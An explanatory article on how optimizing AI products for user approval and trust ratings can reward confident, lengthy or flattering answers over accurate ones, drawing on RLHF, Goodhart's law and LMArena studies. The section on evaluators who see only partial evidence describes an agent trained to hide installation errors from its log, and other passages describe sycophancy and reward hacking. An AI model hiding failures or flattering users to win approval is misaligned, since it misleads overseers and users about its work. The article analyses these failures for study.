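# When product teams optimize for user trust ratings instead of trustworthiness

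## Trust, trustworthiness and the ratings that stand in for them

Companies that build AI assistants and decision aids judge them partly by thumbs-up clicks, satisfaction surveys, users' choices between two answers, return visits, and sometimes questionnaires about trust. All of these are trust ratings in a broad sense, because they measure how reliable or satisfying people find a product. Trustworthiness is how reliable the product actually is, including how accurately it indicates when it may be wrong. A rating can be a fair guide to trustworthiness, especially where users can check the product's output. But a team that optimizes for the rating will keep any change that makes the product seem more reliable, whether or not it is more reliable.

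On LMArena, a public website where visitors type a question, compare two AI models' answers and vote for the better one, one voter chose an answer that equated a 9-inch round cake pan with a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer explained that the two hold different volumes. (The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so at equal depth the rectangular pan holds nearly twice as much.) Surge AI, the data-labelling company that published the case, thinks the wrong answer won because it looked more confident. This is weak evidence, because Surge AI is guessing at one voter's reason and has a commercial interest in criticizing volunteer voting.

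Medical advice provides stronger evidence. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a telemedicine site where registered physicians reply to patients, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians graded 56% of the model's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. Laypeople then rated a mix of the doctors' and the model's answers without knowing who had written which. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and said they were inclined to follow them. In a companion experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or the model had written each answer. They did about as well as chance, and were roughly as confident when wrong as when right.

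"Low accuracy" is a loose label in that study, since an answer could receive it if most of its grades were "maybe", and models have improved a great deal since. The readers' difficulty in judging accuracy is more likely to last, because patients ask about things they don't know. The readers also found the AI's answers, including the inaccurate ones, easier to understand than the doctors' answers.

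### Well-placed trust

In a lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill discusses advertisements claiming that 50,000 consumers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, and replies that they "jolly well can". Polls about trust are similarly weak evidence of trustworthiness. In 2007 Ipsos MORI found that 90% of British respondents trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. These figures describe the respondents' attitudes and give little help to someone deciding whether to believe a particular doctor. Trust benefits the person who gives it only if the other party deserves it, and people get this wrong in both directions. O'Neill's examples are the investors who trusted Bernard Madoff with their savings and the parents who refused the MMR vaccine. She concludes in a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, that "Intelligently placed and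 intelligently refused trust is the proper aim", rather than more trust as such.

In "Linking Trust to Trustworthiness", O'Neill observes that information about attitudes helps people who want to influence those attitudes, which is why advertisers and political parties like it. A product team reading its satisfaction scores is in much the same position. The scores are good evidence about things users can judge, such as tone, speed and layout. They are evidence about whether the answers were correct only to the extent that users could tell.

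Engineers came to a similar view through accidents. Lee and See (2004) open *Trust in automation* with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They also mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. In other words, trust is a user's belief that a system will do what they rely on it to do.

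Lee and See then plot trust against what the automation can do. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. People above the diagonal trust too much and misuse the system by accepting its output when it is wrong, which researchers now usually call overreliance. People below it trust too little and leave a good tool unused. Resolution and specificity refine this picture in ways that matter for AI products. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time, or just to the system as a whole. Someone who lets an assistant rewrite emails unsupervised but checks every legal citation it produces has specific trust. A single satisfaction score for the whole assistant can't show whether its users behave like that.

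Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust," and design writers have taken it up. In *Designing appropriate trust calibration*, a lesson for interface designers, Uxcel sets the goal as confidence that matches the system's abilities. Scharowski (2024) argues in a psychology dissertation, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, that users of an untrustworthy system may benefit from keeping some active distrust.

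Hardly anyone defends maximum trust as the goal, but calibrated trust is hard to measure. A team has to know how often the system is right on each task and compare that with what users believe. A trust rating measures only what users believe. Some changes that improve calibration, such as a warning about a weak spot, should lower trust on some tasks, and a team that watches only the rating would record them as failures.

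### What product teams measure

The common trust ratings differ in who gives them and in how much that person can know at the time.

| Measure | Who answers | When | What the answerer can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction survey | Users who accept an invitation | After a session, or weeks into use | Whether the product felt useful; errors only if they have come to light |
| Thumbs feedback | The users who bother to click | Usually just after reading one answer | Tone, length, apparent fit to the question; correctness only if they can check it |
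| Side-by-side choice | Paid raters, volunteers or ordinary users | With both answers on the screen | How the answers differ; the facts only if they know the subject or look it up |
| Return visits | Nobody: the company logs behaviour | Over days or months | What experience has taught the user, mixed with habit, price and lack of alternatives |
| Trust questionnaire | Study participants or a user panel | After a demonstration or a period of use | A general impression, plus any failures they noticed |

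Much depends on the last column, which varies with the task as well as the measure. A programmer can run the code before rating it, but a patient who gives advice a thumbs-up may not learn that it was bad until months after the rating was recorded, if at all.

Return visits look better in this respect, because they come late enough for mistakes to surface. But they measure reliance, a behaviour, which Lee and See distinguish from trust, an attitude, because people rely on systems for reasons other than trust. Operators with little confidence in their own skill rely on automation more, while others trust it but leave it off because switching it on takes too long. A user who comes back every day may trust the assistant, or may have a deadline and no better option.

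### Two trust questionnaires

Researchers rely heavily on questionnaires to measure trust. The Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, is the most common one in studies of AI. It has twelve statements, which respondents rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "the system is dependable", and five express distrust. The designers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the scores on the distrust items and average all twelve into one score.

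Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether that works for AI. They showed 1,485 Americans two short videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, with one system behaving well and the other badly. The good chatbot said that a mouse is smaller than an elephant. The bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. Trust averaged 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, while distrust averaged 2.31 and 4.81. The results for the car were similar.

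Scharowski and colleagues used factor analysis to test whether people's answers moved together as they would if they reflected one underlying attitude. A one-attitude model fitted the data poorly, with a fit index of .887 against a target of at least .95. A model with two attitudes, trust and distrust, reached .952. It also improved on a second index but still missed the researchers' target, and they concede that the split may partly reflect the negative wording of some items. A middling single score is therefore ambiguous, because it can come from a user who has caught the system in errors and now distrusts it, or from one who has barely used it and has no view. The researchers advise reporting the trust and distrust scores separately.

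Their result partly supports the questionnaire, whose scores tracked trustworthiness when the chatbot made errors that any adult would spot. A patient reading about drug interactions can't spot errors as easily, and the experiment provides no evidence that the scores would have fallen if the chatbot had been wrong about something its viewers didn't know.

The second questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, comes from research on robots. *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) describes a version in which people rate a robot or other agent from 0 to 7 on sixteen words and phrases, four for each of four qualities: reliable (with "predictable" and "consistent"), capable ("skilled", "meticulous"), ethical ("principled", "has integrity") and sincere ("candid", "genuine"). Every item also has a "Does Not Fit" box, so people don't have to rate an agent on a quality that doesn't apply to it.

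Version 2 of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) has twenty items and adds benevolence. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) report that 92 people sorted 41 trust-related terms into piles of their own devising, and the piles fell into five groups. But when people rate an actual robot or person, the five scores tend to rise and fall together, and statistical analysis typically finds only two factors, roughly performance and morals. Some evidence suggests that the subscales can vary separately, since news of an agent's kindness moved the benevolence score more than the others. Malle and Ullman say that further validation is necessary. Expert reviewers for a catalogue of such scales found no factor test or validity test in the version 2 paper itself (*Multidimensional Measure of Trust*, 2024), and much of the detail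 is in Ullman's dissertation.

Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can you trust your trust measure?*, added a "Does Not Fit" box to several trust questionnaires so that participants could mark items as not applicable. Participants used it, particularly for the social side of trust. Without the box, they would have had to make up a number for those items.

Newer questionnaires measure trust in language models specifically. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a six-item questionnaire that separates trust based on reasoning from trust based on feeling. Scores rose with extraversion and openness to experience and fell with neuroticism, so a trust score partly reflects the respondent's personality.

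### How users infer reliability from cues

Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, so users infer it from cues. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in a trustworthiness assessment model that draws on the psychology of how people judge strangers. For example, people who meet someone talkative in bright clothes infer, sometimes wrongly, that the person is an extravert. With an AI system, the cues might be a published accuracy figure, the time an answer takes, the company's logo, an explanation beside the output, or a colleague's recommendation. The user combines these cues into a judgment of the system, called its perceived trustworthiness, which may not match its actual trustworthiness.

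Users' trust matches a system's trustworthiness only if relevant cues (those that correlate with reliability) exist and users have access to them, notice them and weigh them correctly. Each condition can fail on its own. The quality of the training data is relevant, but users rarely have access to it. A company can publish its test results behind a faint link that few people notice. Laypeople tend to give a handful of their own experiences more weight than large-scale testing. A humanlike manner raises trust, even though designers can give one to any system, reliable or not.

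Lee and See collected similar findings about websites two decades earlier. In a survey of over 1,400 people, credibility depended heavily on features such as response speed, a listed street address and photographs of the organisation.

The model makes it fairly easy to see how optimizing for ratings goes wrong. To improve a relevant cue such as a track record of correct answers, a team has to make the system more accurate, which is slow and expensive. A warmer voice or a tidier layout costs much less. If users give the layout enough weight, both kinds of work raise the rating, and no one can tell from the rating alone which kind the team did. The model can't be used to estimate how large this effect is in practice, because it is conceptual and has no measured weights.

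Schlicker and colleagues add that trustworthiness depends on what the user needs. A diagnostic aid that is right 85% of the time may be good enough for a novice but less accurate than an expert working alone. In another of their examples, a skin-cancer classifier is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin. If two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, both want 90% accuracy, the same product is more trustworthy for the first than for the second, and an average rating hides this difference.

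### How ratings enter training and release

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the main way people's judgements of answers shape a language model. Developers start with a model that already writes fluently, have it produce two answers to the same prompt, and ask a person which is better. Thousands of these choices make up the preference data. The developers then adjust the model to produce more of the kind of answer people are likely to prefer. Training involves far more answers than people could read, so the developers need a stand-in for the human judge.

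The stand-in is the reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Developers tune the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, then train the main model to get high scores. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so truth affects the scores only through people's choices. A vote like the one about the cake pan would therefore raise the wrong answer's score. Researchers call it reward hacking when the main model finds ways to raise its score that don't serve the purpose behind it.

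An A/B test comes later, when a new version is nearly ready. The company randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the groups on measures such as thumbs-up rates or return visits. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. The test therefore gives strong evidence, but only about what it measures. For this reason, teams often add guardrail metrics, which must not get worse if the change is to be released. OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly on the basis of favourable A/B results, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

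A system's calibration, as distinct from the calibration of its user's trust, is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an assistant marks 100 answers as "90% sure", about 90 of them should be correct; if only 60 are, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Testers group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A small average gap is good but of limited use, because a system that reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet doesn't help its user decide which answers to check.

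## How a rating can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose that users check some of an assistant's answers and judge the rest by how they sound. They approve a checked answer if it is correct and an unchecked one if it is convincing. Let v be the share of answers they check, a the share that are correct, and p the share that would convince someone who didn't check. Then:

approval = v × a + (1 − v) × p

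A crude model shows how a less accurate product can get a better rating. Say a team has two versions of its assistant. Version A's answers are correct 80% of the time and convincing 60% of the time, while version B's are correct 70% of the time and convincing 90% of the time. Users check one answer in five and approve it if it is correct. They approve the rest if they are convincing. A's approval is then 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 60% = 64%, and B's is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 90% = 86%. A team that goes by approval will release B, whose answers are wrong 30% of the time instead of 20%.

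Version A is 10 points ahead on checked answers and 30 points behind on unchecked ones. It therefore wins only if checked answers outnumber unchecked ones by more than three to one, which means v has to exceed 0.75. (At exactly 0.75, both versions get 75%.) More generally, if A leads in accuracy by Δa and B leads in persuasiveness by Δp, A gets the higher approval when v × Δa > (1 − v) × Δp, which rearranges to:

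v > Δp / (Δa + Δp)

The share of answers users have to check for A, the more accurate version, to be rated higher depends only on the relative size of the two leads. If the leads are equal, users have to check more than half of the answers. If B is 2 points more convincing and A is 10 points more accurate, checking 17% is enough.

An extra point of accuracy adds v points of approval, while an extra point of persuasiveness adds 1 − v. When v is 0.2, a point of persuasiveness adds four times as much approval as a point of accuracy, so a team could give up three points of accuracy for one point of persuasiveness and its rating would still rise slightly.

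### How much users check

Good figures for v are scarce. In a consumer survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 29.9% of respondents said they regularly check chatbot answers, 34.6% only sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never. These are shares of people, whereas v is a share of answers. If the regular checkers checked every answer, the occasional ones half and the others none, v would be about 0.47, well below the 0.75 that version A needs. The true figure is probably lower, since "regularly" doesn't mean "always" and people may overstate how often they check.

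How much users check may also depend on the product. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared conversations in which its assistant Claude produced a finished item, such as a document or a program, with those in which it didn't. Users who got a finished item were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning. The sample was nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026, according to The Decoder, and 12.3% of them contained such items. This is only a correlation, and some users may have tested the program or document outside the chat. But if polish does discourage checking, it raises version B's approval, because B is more convincing than it is accurate, and lowers version A's.

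### Why more votes don't remove the bias

If each version gets 100 votes, the 95% margin of error on B's 22-point lead is about 12 points. With 10,000 votes each it is about 1.2 points, and with a million it is about 0.1. The lead stays at 22 points because the votes accurately measure approval among users who check a fifth of the answers. More votes make the team more certain that users prefer B, even though B is less accurate.

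Averaging removes errors that go in different directions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this to raters who are tired or distressed. The effect of a rater's condition fades as the data grow if it shifts judgments up as often as down, but a persistent shift in one direction remains even when raters work independently, and the reward model can learn it. Raters who share the same working conditions may also make correlated errors, so 1,000 ratings can contain less information than 1,000 independent ones would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose the effect of distress as a hypothesis and haven't measured it, but the same reasoning applies to any shared bias, including a preference for confident prose.

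Vaccination surveys provide a real example, because official records later showed the right answer. In May 2021, a survey run through Facebook was collecting about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated the share of vaccinated American adults by 17 percentage points, according to Oxford Sparks' *Key surveys overestimate COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA* (2021). *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) calls this an instance of the "Big Data Paradox", in which a larger sample narrows the confidence interval around a wrong number. In India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for one with 2,700, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. Those surveys were wrong because their respondents were unrepresentative, but in the approval model even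 a perfectly representative sample of users would still prefer B, because the problem is what the raters can see.

### If correct answers are also more convincing

In the approval model, a check always gives the right verdict, users check convincing and unconvincing answers equally often, and they rate an answer before its consequences show. The model also uses the same persuasiveness figure for correct and wrong answers. In practice, correct answers may well convince more often, for instance because they fit better with what the reader already knows.

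This doesn't necessarily rescue the rating. The table splits each version's persuasiveness into two parts and leaves the totals unchanged.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Correct answers that convince | 70% | 96% |
| Wrong answers that convince | 20% | 76% |
| All answers that convince | 60% | 90% |
| Approval when users check 20% | 64% | 86% |
| Approved answers that are wrong | 5% | 21% |

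Correct answers are more convincing than wrong ones in both versions, but B's rating is still 22 points higher. About a fifth of the answers that B's users approve are wrong.

Approval tracks accuracy better when correct answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, provided both versions present their answers in the same way. If correct answers convince users 70% of the time and wrong ones 20% in both versions, the more accurate version gets higher approval at any value of v. When v is 0.2, each point of accuracy adds 0.6 points of approval, compared with 0.2 in the simple model. Approval is therefore a fairly good guide to changes that affect only the content of answers, but a poor one to changes that also affect their style.

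*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a related result about how the frequency of a trait changes when developers train a language model towards high scores from a reward model. Light training makes the trait more common if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it, and less common if they score lower. So light training on approval should reduce errors if wrong answers score lower on average.

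Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on sycophancy, using prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. They then had a language model produce several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the top score. As they increased the number of replies, agreement with the user's mistake rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. Optimizing for the same reward model can therefore make a product more truthful on most questions and less truthful on a large minority.

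### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers try to use them to steer the economy. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and all four can affect a team that optimizes for approval.

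Regressional Goodhart occurs because any imperfect measure reflects both the goal and noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If a team tests twenty versions of an assistant, and their ratings depend equally on accuracy and on unrelated luck, the winner's expected lead in accuracy will be only half its lead in the rating. No measure avoids this effect completely, but it is fairly benign because the winner is still more accurate than average, just by less than the team hoped. Accuracy falls only when something that raises the rating also lowers accuracy, as persuasiveness does in the choice between A and B.

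Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches cases unlike those in which the measure worked. For example, an assistant might answer a question correctly 80% of the time. Another 19% of its answers are wrong and unconvincing, and the last 1% are wrong but so persuasive that the reward model scores them above every correct answer. If the company generates four candidates and shows the user the one with the highest score, the error rate drops from 20% to about 4%. If it generates 100, the chance that at least one is a persuasive wrong answer is 63%, so the error rate is also 63%. The average score of the answer shown rises as the number of candidates grows. A team that tried only four candidates would see accuracy improve and might wrongly conclude that generating more would be better.

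El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of over-optimizing a measure depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. They call the result a weak Goodhart's law if over-optimizing is merely useless for the true goal, and a strong one if it does harm. Rare but very large errors make the strong version more likely.

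Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to advance a goal by raising a measure that correlates with it but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as its example. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Training a model to score well on that reward model then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

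Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known case is the cobra effect, named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In their model, the other party changes something that affects the measure but had previously been constant. Companies can create this situation by rewarding product teams for approval. If every past version had much the same tone and layout, differences in approval came mainly from accuracy, so the company's records will show that approval is a good guide to accuracy. Approval stops being a good guide once the team has a reason to work on tone and layout.

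### When evaluators see only part of what happened

An AI system can also learn to mislead its evaluators simply because training rewards the behaviour that looks best to them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem when evaluators see only part of what the system does. For example, people who click thumbs-up on a ChatGPT answer based on a web search usually haven't seen the pages it drew on.

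In Lang and colleagues' model, each run of the system has a true value to the evaluator, who sees only some evidence of the run, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and uses it to calculate the run's expected value. When comparing two runs, the evaluator chooses between them with the probabilities given by the standard reward-model formula, using these expected values as the scores. The training procedure wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything. They prove that if the same events always leave the same evidence, RLHF favours the behaviour with the highest value as judged from that evidence, even with infinitely many comparisons.

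Apparent and true value are related as follows, where each term is an average over many runs:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues use these terms to define two failures, each relative to the behaviour that is truly best. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the system by more, so its behaviour looks better. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the system by less, but its behaviour is worse because the system has given up something of value to make a good impression. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole hour's meeting going over last week's work. The supervisor is better informed, but there is no time left to discuss what to do next.

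The paper's main theorem is that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training settles on a behaviour that looks best but isn't, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best. This follows from the equation. Compared with the best behaviour, the learned one has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so it must have more overestimation (deceptive inflation), less underestimation (overjustification), or both.

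In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator reads only the log. The agent can run the CUDA installation normally, or add a command that keeps any error message out of the log. It can also stop after the drivers. Suppose the evaluator sees a log that doesn't mention CUDA and thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped early or hid a failure. The possible outcomes then have these values:

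| What happened | What the log shows about CUDA | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed, error shown | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

If the installation works half the time, an agent that shows its errors has an average value of (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 and appears to have the same value. An agent that hides them has an average value of (11 − 5)/2 = 3.0 but appears to have a value of (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors. This is deceptive inflation, and the average overestimate is 1.5.

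A more suspicious evaluator would prevent it in this case. Once the evaluator thinks a silent log is more than 5/6 likely to mean a hidden failure, hiding an error looks worse than showing it. But too much suspicion can cause a different problem, called overjustification. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the evaluator thinks a silent log is 90% likely to mean a hidden failure. The agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but the evaluator values the resulting silent log at −4.4. Trying the installation openly is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the agent to make the open attempt, even though it will probably fail, because it proves that the agent isn't hiding anything.

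In this example, Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices, and the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the point the theory predicted. The simulation confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often real products behave this way, though the paper cites experiments in which RLHF produced models that mislead people. The simulated evaluator is also unrealistic, since people don't compute expected values over everything a system might have done. Lang and colleagues regard this assumption as optimistic and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. A less favourable assumption is that the evaluator doesn't know how the system tends to behave. An ideal reasoner who knew this exactly would, on average, value the system correctly.

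Developers could try to correct for what evaluators can't see. When Lang and colleagues gave the training procedure an exact description of the evaluator's beliefs, it found the truly best behaviour in three of four test cases. It failed in the case worked through above, with even odds of success and 50% suspicion. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the procedure can't infer from the evaluator's choices which setting the evaluator would prefer. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), simplifies the task by describing evaluators' beliefs using a few features of the system's behaviour instead of complete histories, but some of this ambiguity can remain.

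## What people reward when they judge an answer

In the approval model, p is how often an answer convinces someone who doesn't check it. Several features, including length, confident wording and citations, raise p whether or not the answer is correct. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed how an answer was written and measured the effect on people's judgments. The rest comes from votes and is weaker, because a longer answer may win votes by being better.

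### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to write some answers "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and others as if they didn't know the topic. Crowdworkers then marked each answer for seven kinds of error. Since the instructions might have changed how many errors the models made, the researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The table gives the share of answers that the crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

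| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers reported the fewest. The crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but about one-eleventh as many in assertive ones.

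These crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked, and median pay was a little over £13 an hour, so a typical pair probably took them less than three minutes. In the approval model, asking people to check doesn't raise v much if checking is slow and they are paid per item.

The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims, which may be why they had fewer errors, and the models refused 24% of the cautious tasks compared with 3.5% normally. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased. But such a large difference between the two groups is hard to explain by the researchers' strictness alone, because the same researchers also marked the cautious answers.

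Other crowdworkers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. Assertiveness and overall score had a correlation of 0.68, though this doesn't show whether people liked assertive answers or found good answers more assertive. In an earlier round with 900 answers, the researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less, so an answer can easily score well despite them.

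Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve this. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly called it irrelevant, but they also rated it as less factual, even though showing it with the wrong prompt didn't change its facts. Their general impression of the answer seems to have influenced how they judged its details.

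### The penalty for hedging

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters disliked expressions of doubt but gave no extra credit for expressions of certainty. The researchers searched four public sets of preference data for hedges, such as "I think" or "perhaps", and for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters picked hedged text 9% less often than plain text. They also preferred plain text to text with expressions of certainty, again by 9%.

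The penalty for hedging is modest and may be partly deserved. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, the hedged answers were right 32% of the time and the emphatic ones 53%. A rater who marks down hedged answers will therefore mark down some wrong ones. But the hedge is useful to the reader, and a model that learns to leave it out will give the same wrong answer without the warning. A public reward model trained on these data already scored plain openings at 4.03 on average and hedged ones at −1.86.

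Losing the warning matters because people rely on a plain statement about as much as on a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about the capitals of obscure countries and only the first words of an AI's reply, then had them choose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on nearly 90% of the replies that began with an expression of certainty and nearly 90% of those that began plainly. When the reply began with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

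### Longer explanations and the calibration gap

Longer answers also inspire more confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 US residents read a model's answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all long superseded.

Users don't normally see the probability a language model assigns to its own answer. Steyvers and colleagues compared both this probability and readers' confidence in the answer with how often the model was right. The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well readers' confidence does. In the paper's illustration, the model assigns its answer a 46% chance of being correct, while a person who reads its fluent explanation says 95%. With ordinary explanations,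 readers' calibration error was much larger than the model's in every version of the experiment. On the exam questions, this was mainly because readers were overconfident.

Part of that gap comes from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time. Someone used to easier questions would have looked overconfident here.

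A second measure, the discrimination gap, avoids this problem because it ignores the overall level of confidence. When one correct and one incorrect answer are picked at random, the model's internal confidence was higher for the correct one 75–78% of the time, and the readers' confidence was higher for it 59–60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful reached the readers.

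In a second experiment with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third group of replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers were more confident after a short explanation than after none, and more confident still after a long one. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, which means the results were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't. But readers were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a discrimination score of 54% for long explanations and 57% for replies without one.

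The researchers controlled the length, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a count of votes. It applies to readers who can't easily check the answers, because most participants didn't know the exam subjects, and those who read trivia answers were told not to look anything up.

Both gaps shrank when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings of answers that happened to be worded uncertainly when the model's confidence was low and confidently when it was high. But the participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a person what the right one is, and when participants overrode the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

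### Style control on LMArena

LMArena, the public voting site where the wrong cake-pan answer won, began as a research project called Chatbot Arena. It renamed itself Arena in January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users. The site reveals the two models' names only after a visitor has voted (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). This prevents people from choosing an answer because of its brand, but its style can still sway them.

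The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same formula as a standard reward model, but a and b here are the overall strengths of two AI models rather than the scores of two answers. The site publishes these strengths on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

By August 2024, some rankings looked odd. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, stood level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users thought was better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the site, introduced a correction called style control. It adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

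P(A wins) = 1/(1 + e^−s), where s = (a − b) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature (length, headings, lists or bold text). For length, z starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. A 20-word difference therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 words, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 words. LMSYS then normalized these values to make the features comparable. Each g is the weight that voters appear to give the feature. A statistical fit estimates the models' strengths and these weights together from all the votes, and the strengths then show how the models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting.

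Length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If normalization means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of votes between equally strong models, equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on the leaderboard. The same difference in lists, headings or bold text adds less than one percentage point. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists.

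The correction moved some models a long way, as these examples from the overall ranking show.

| Model | Rank from votes alone | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

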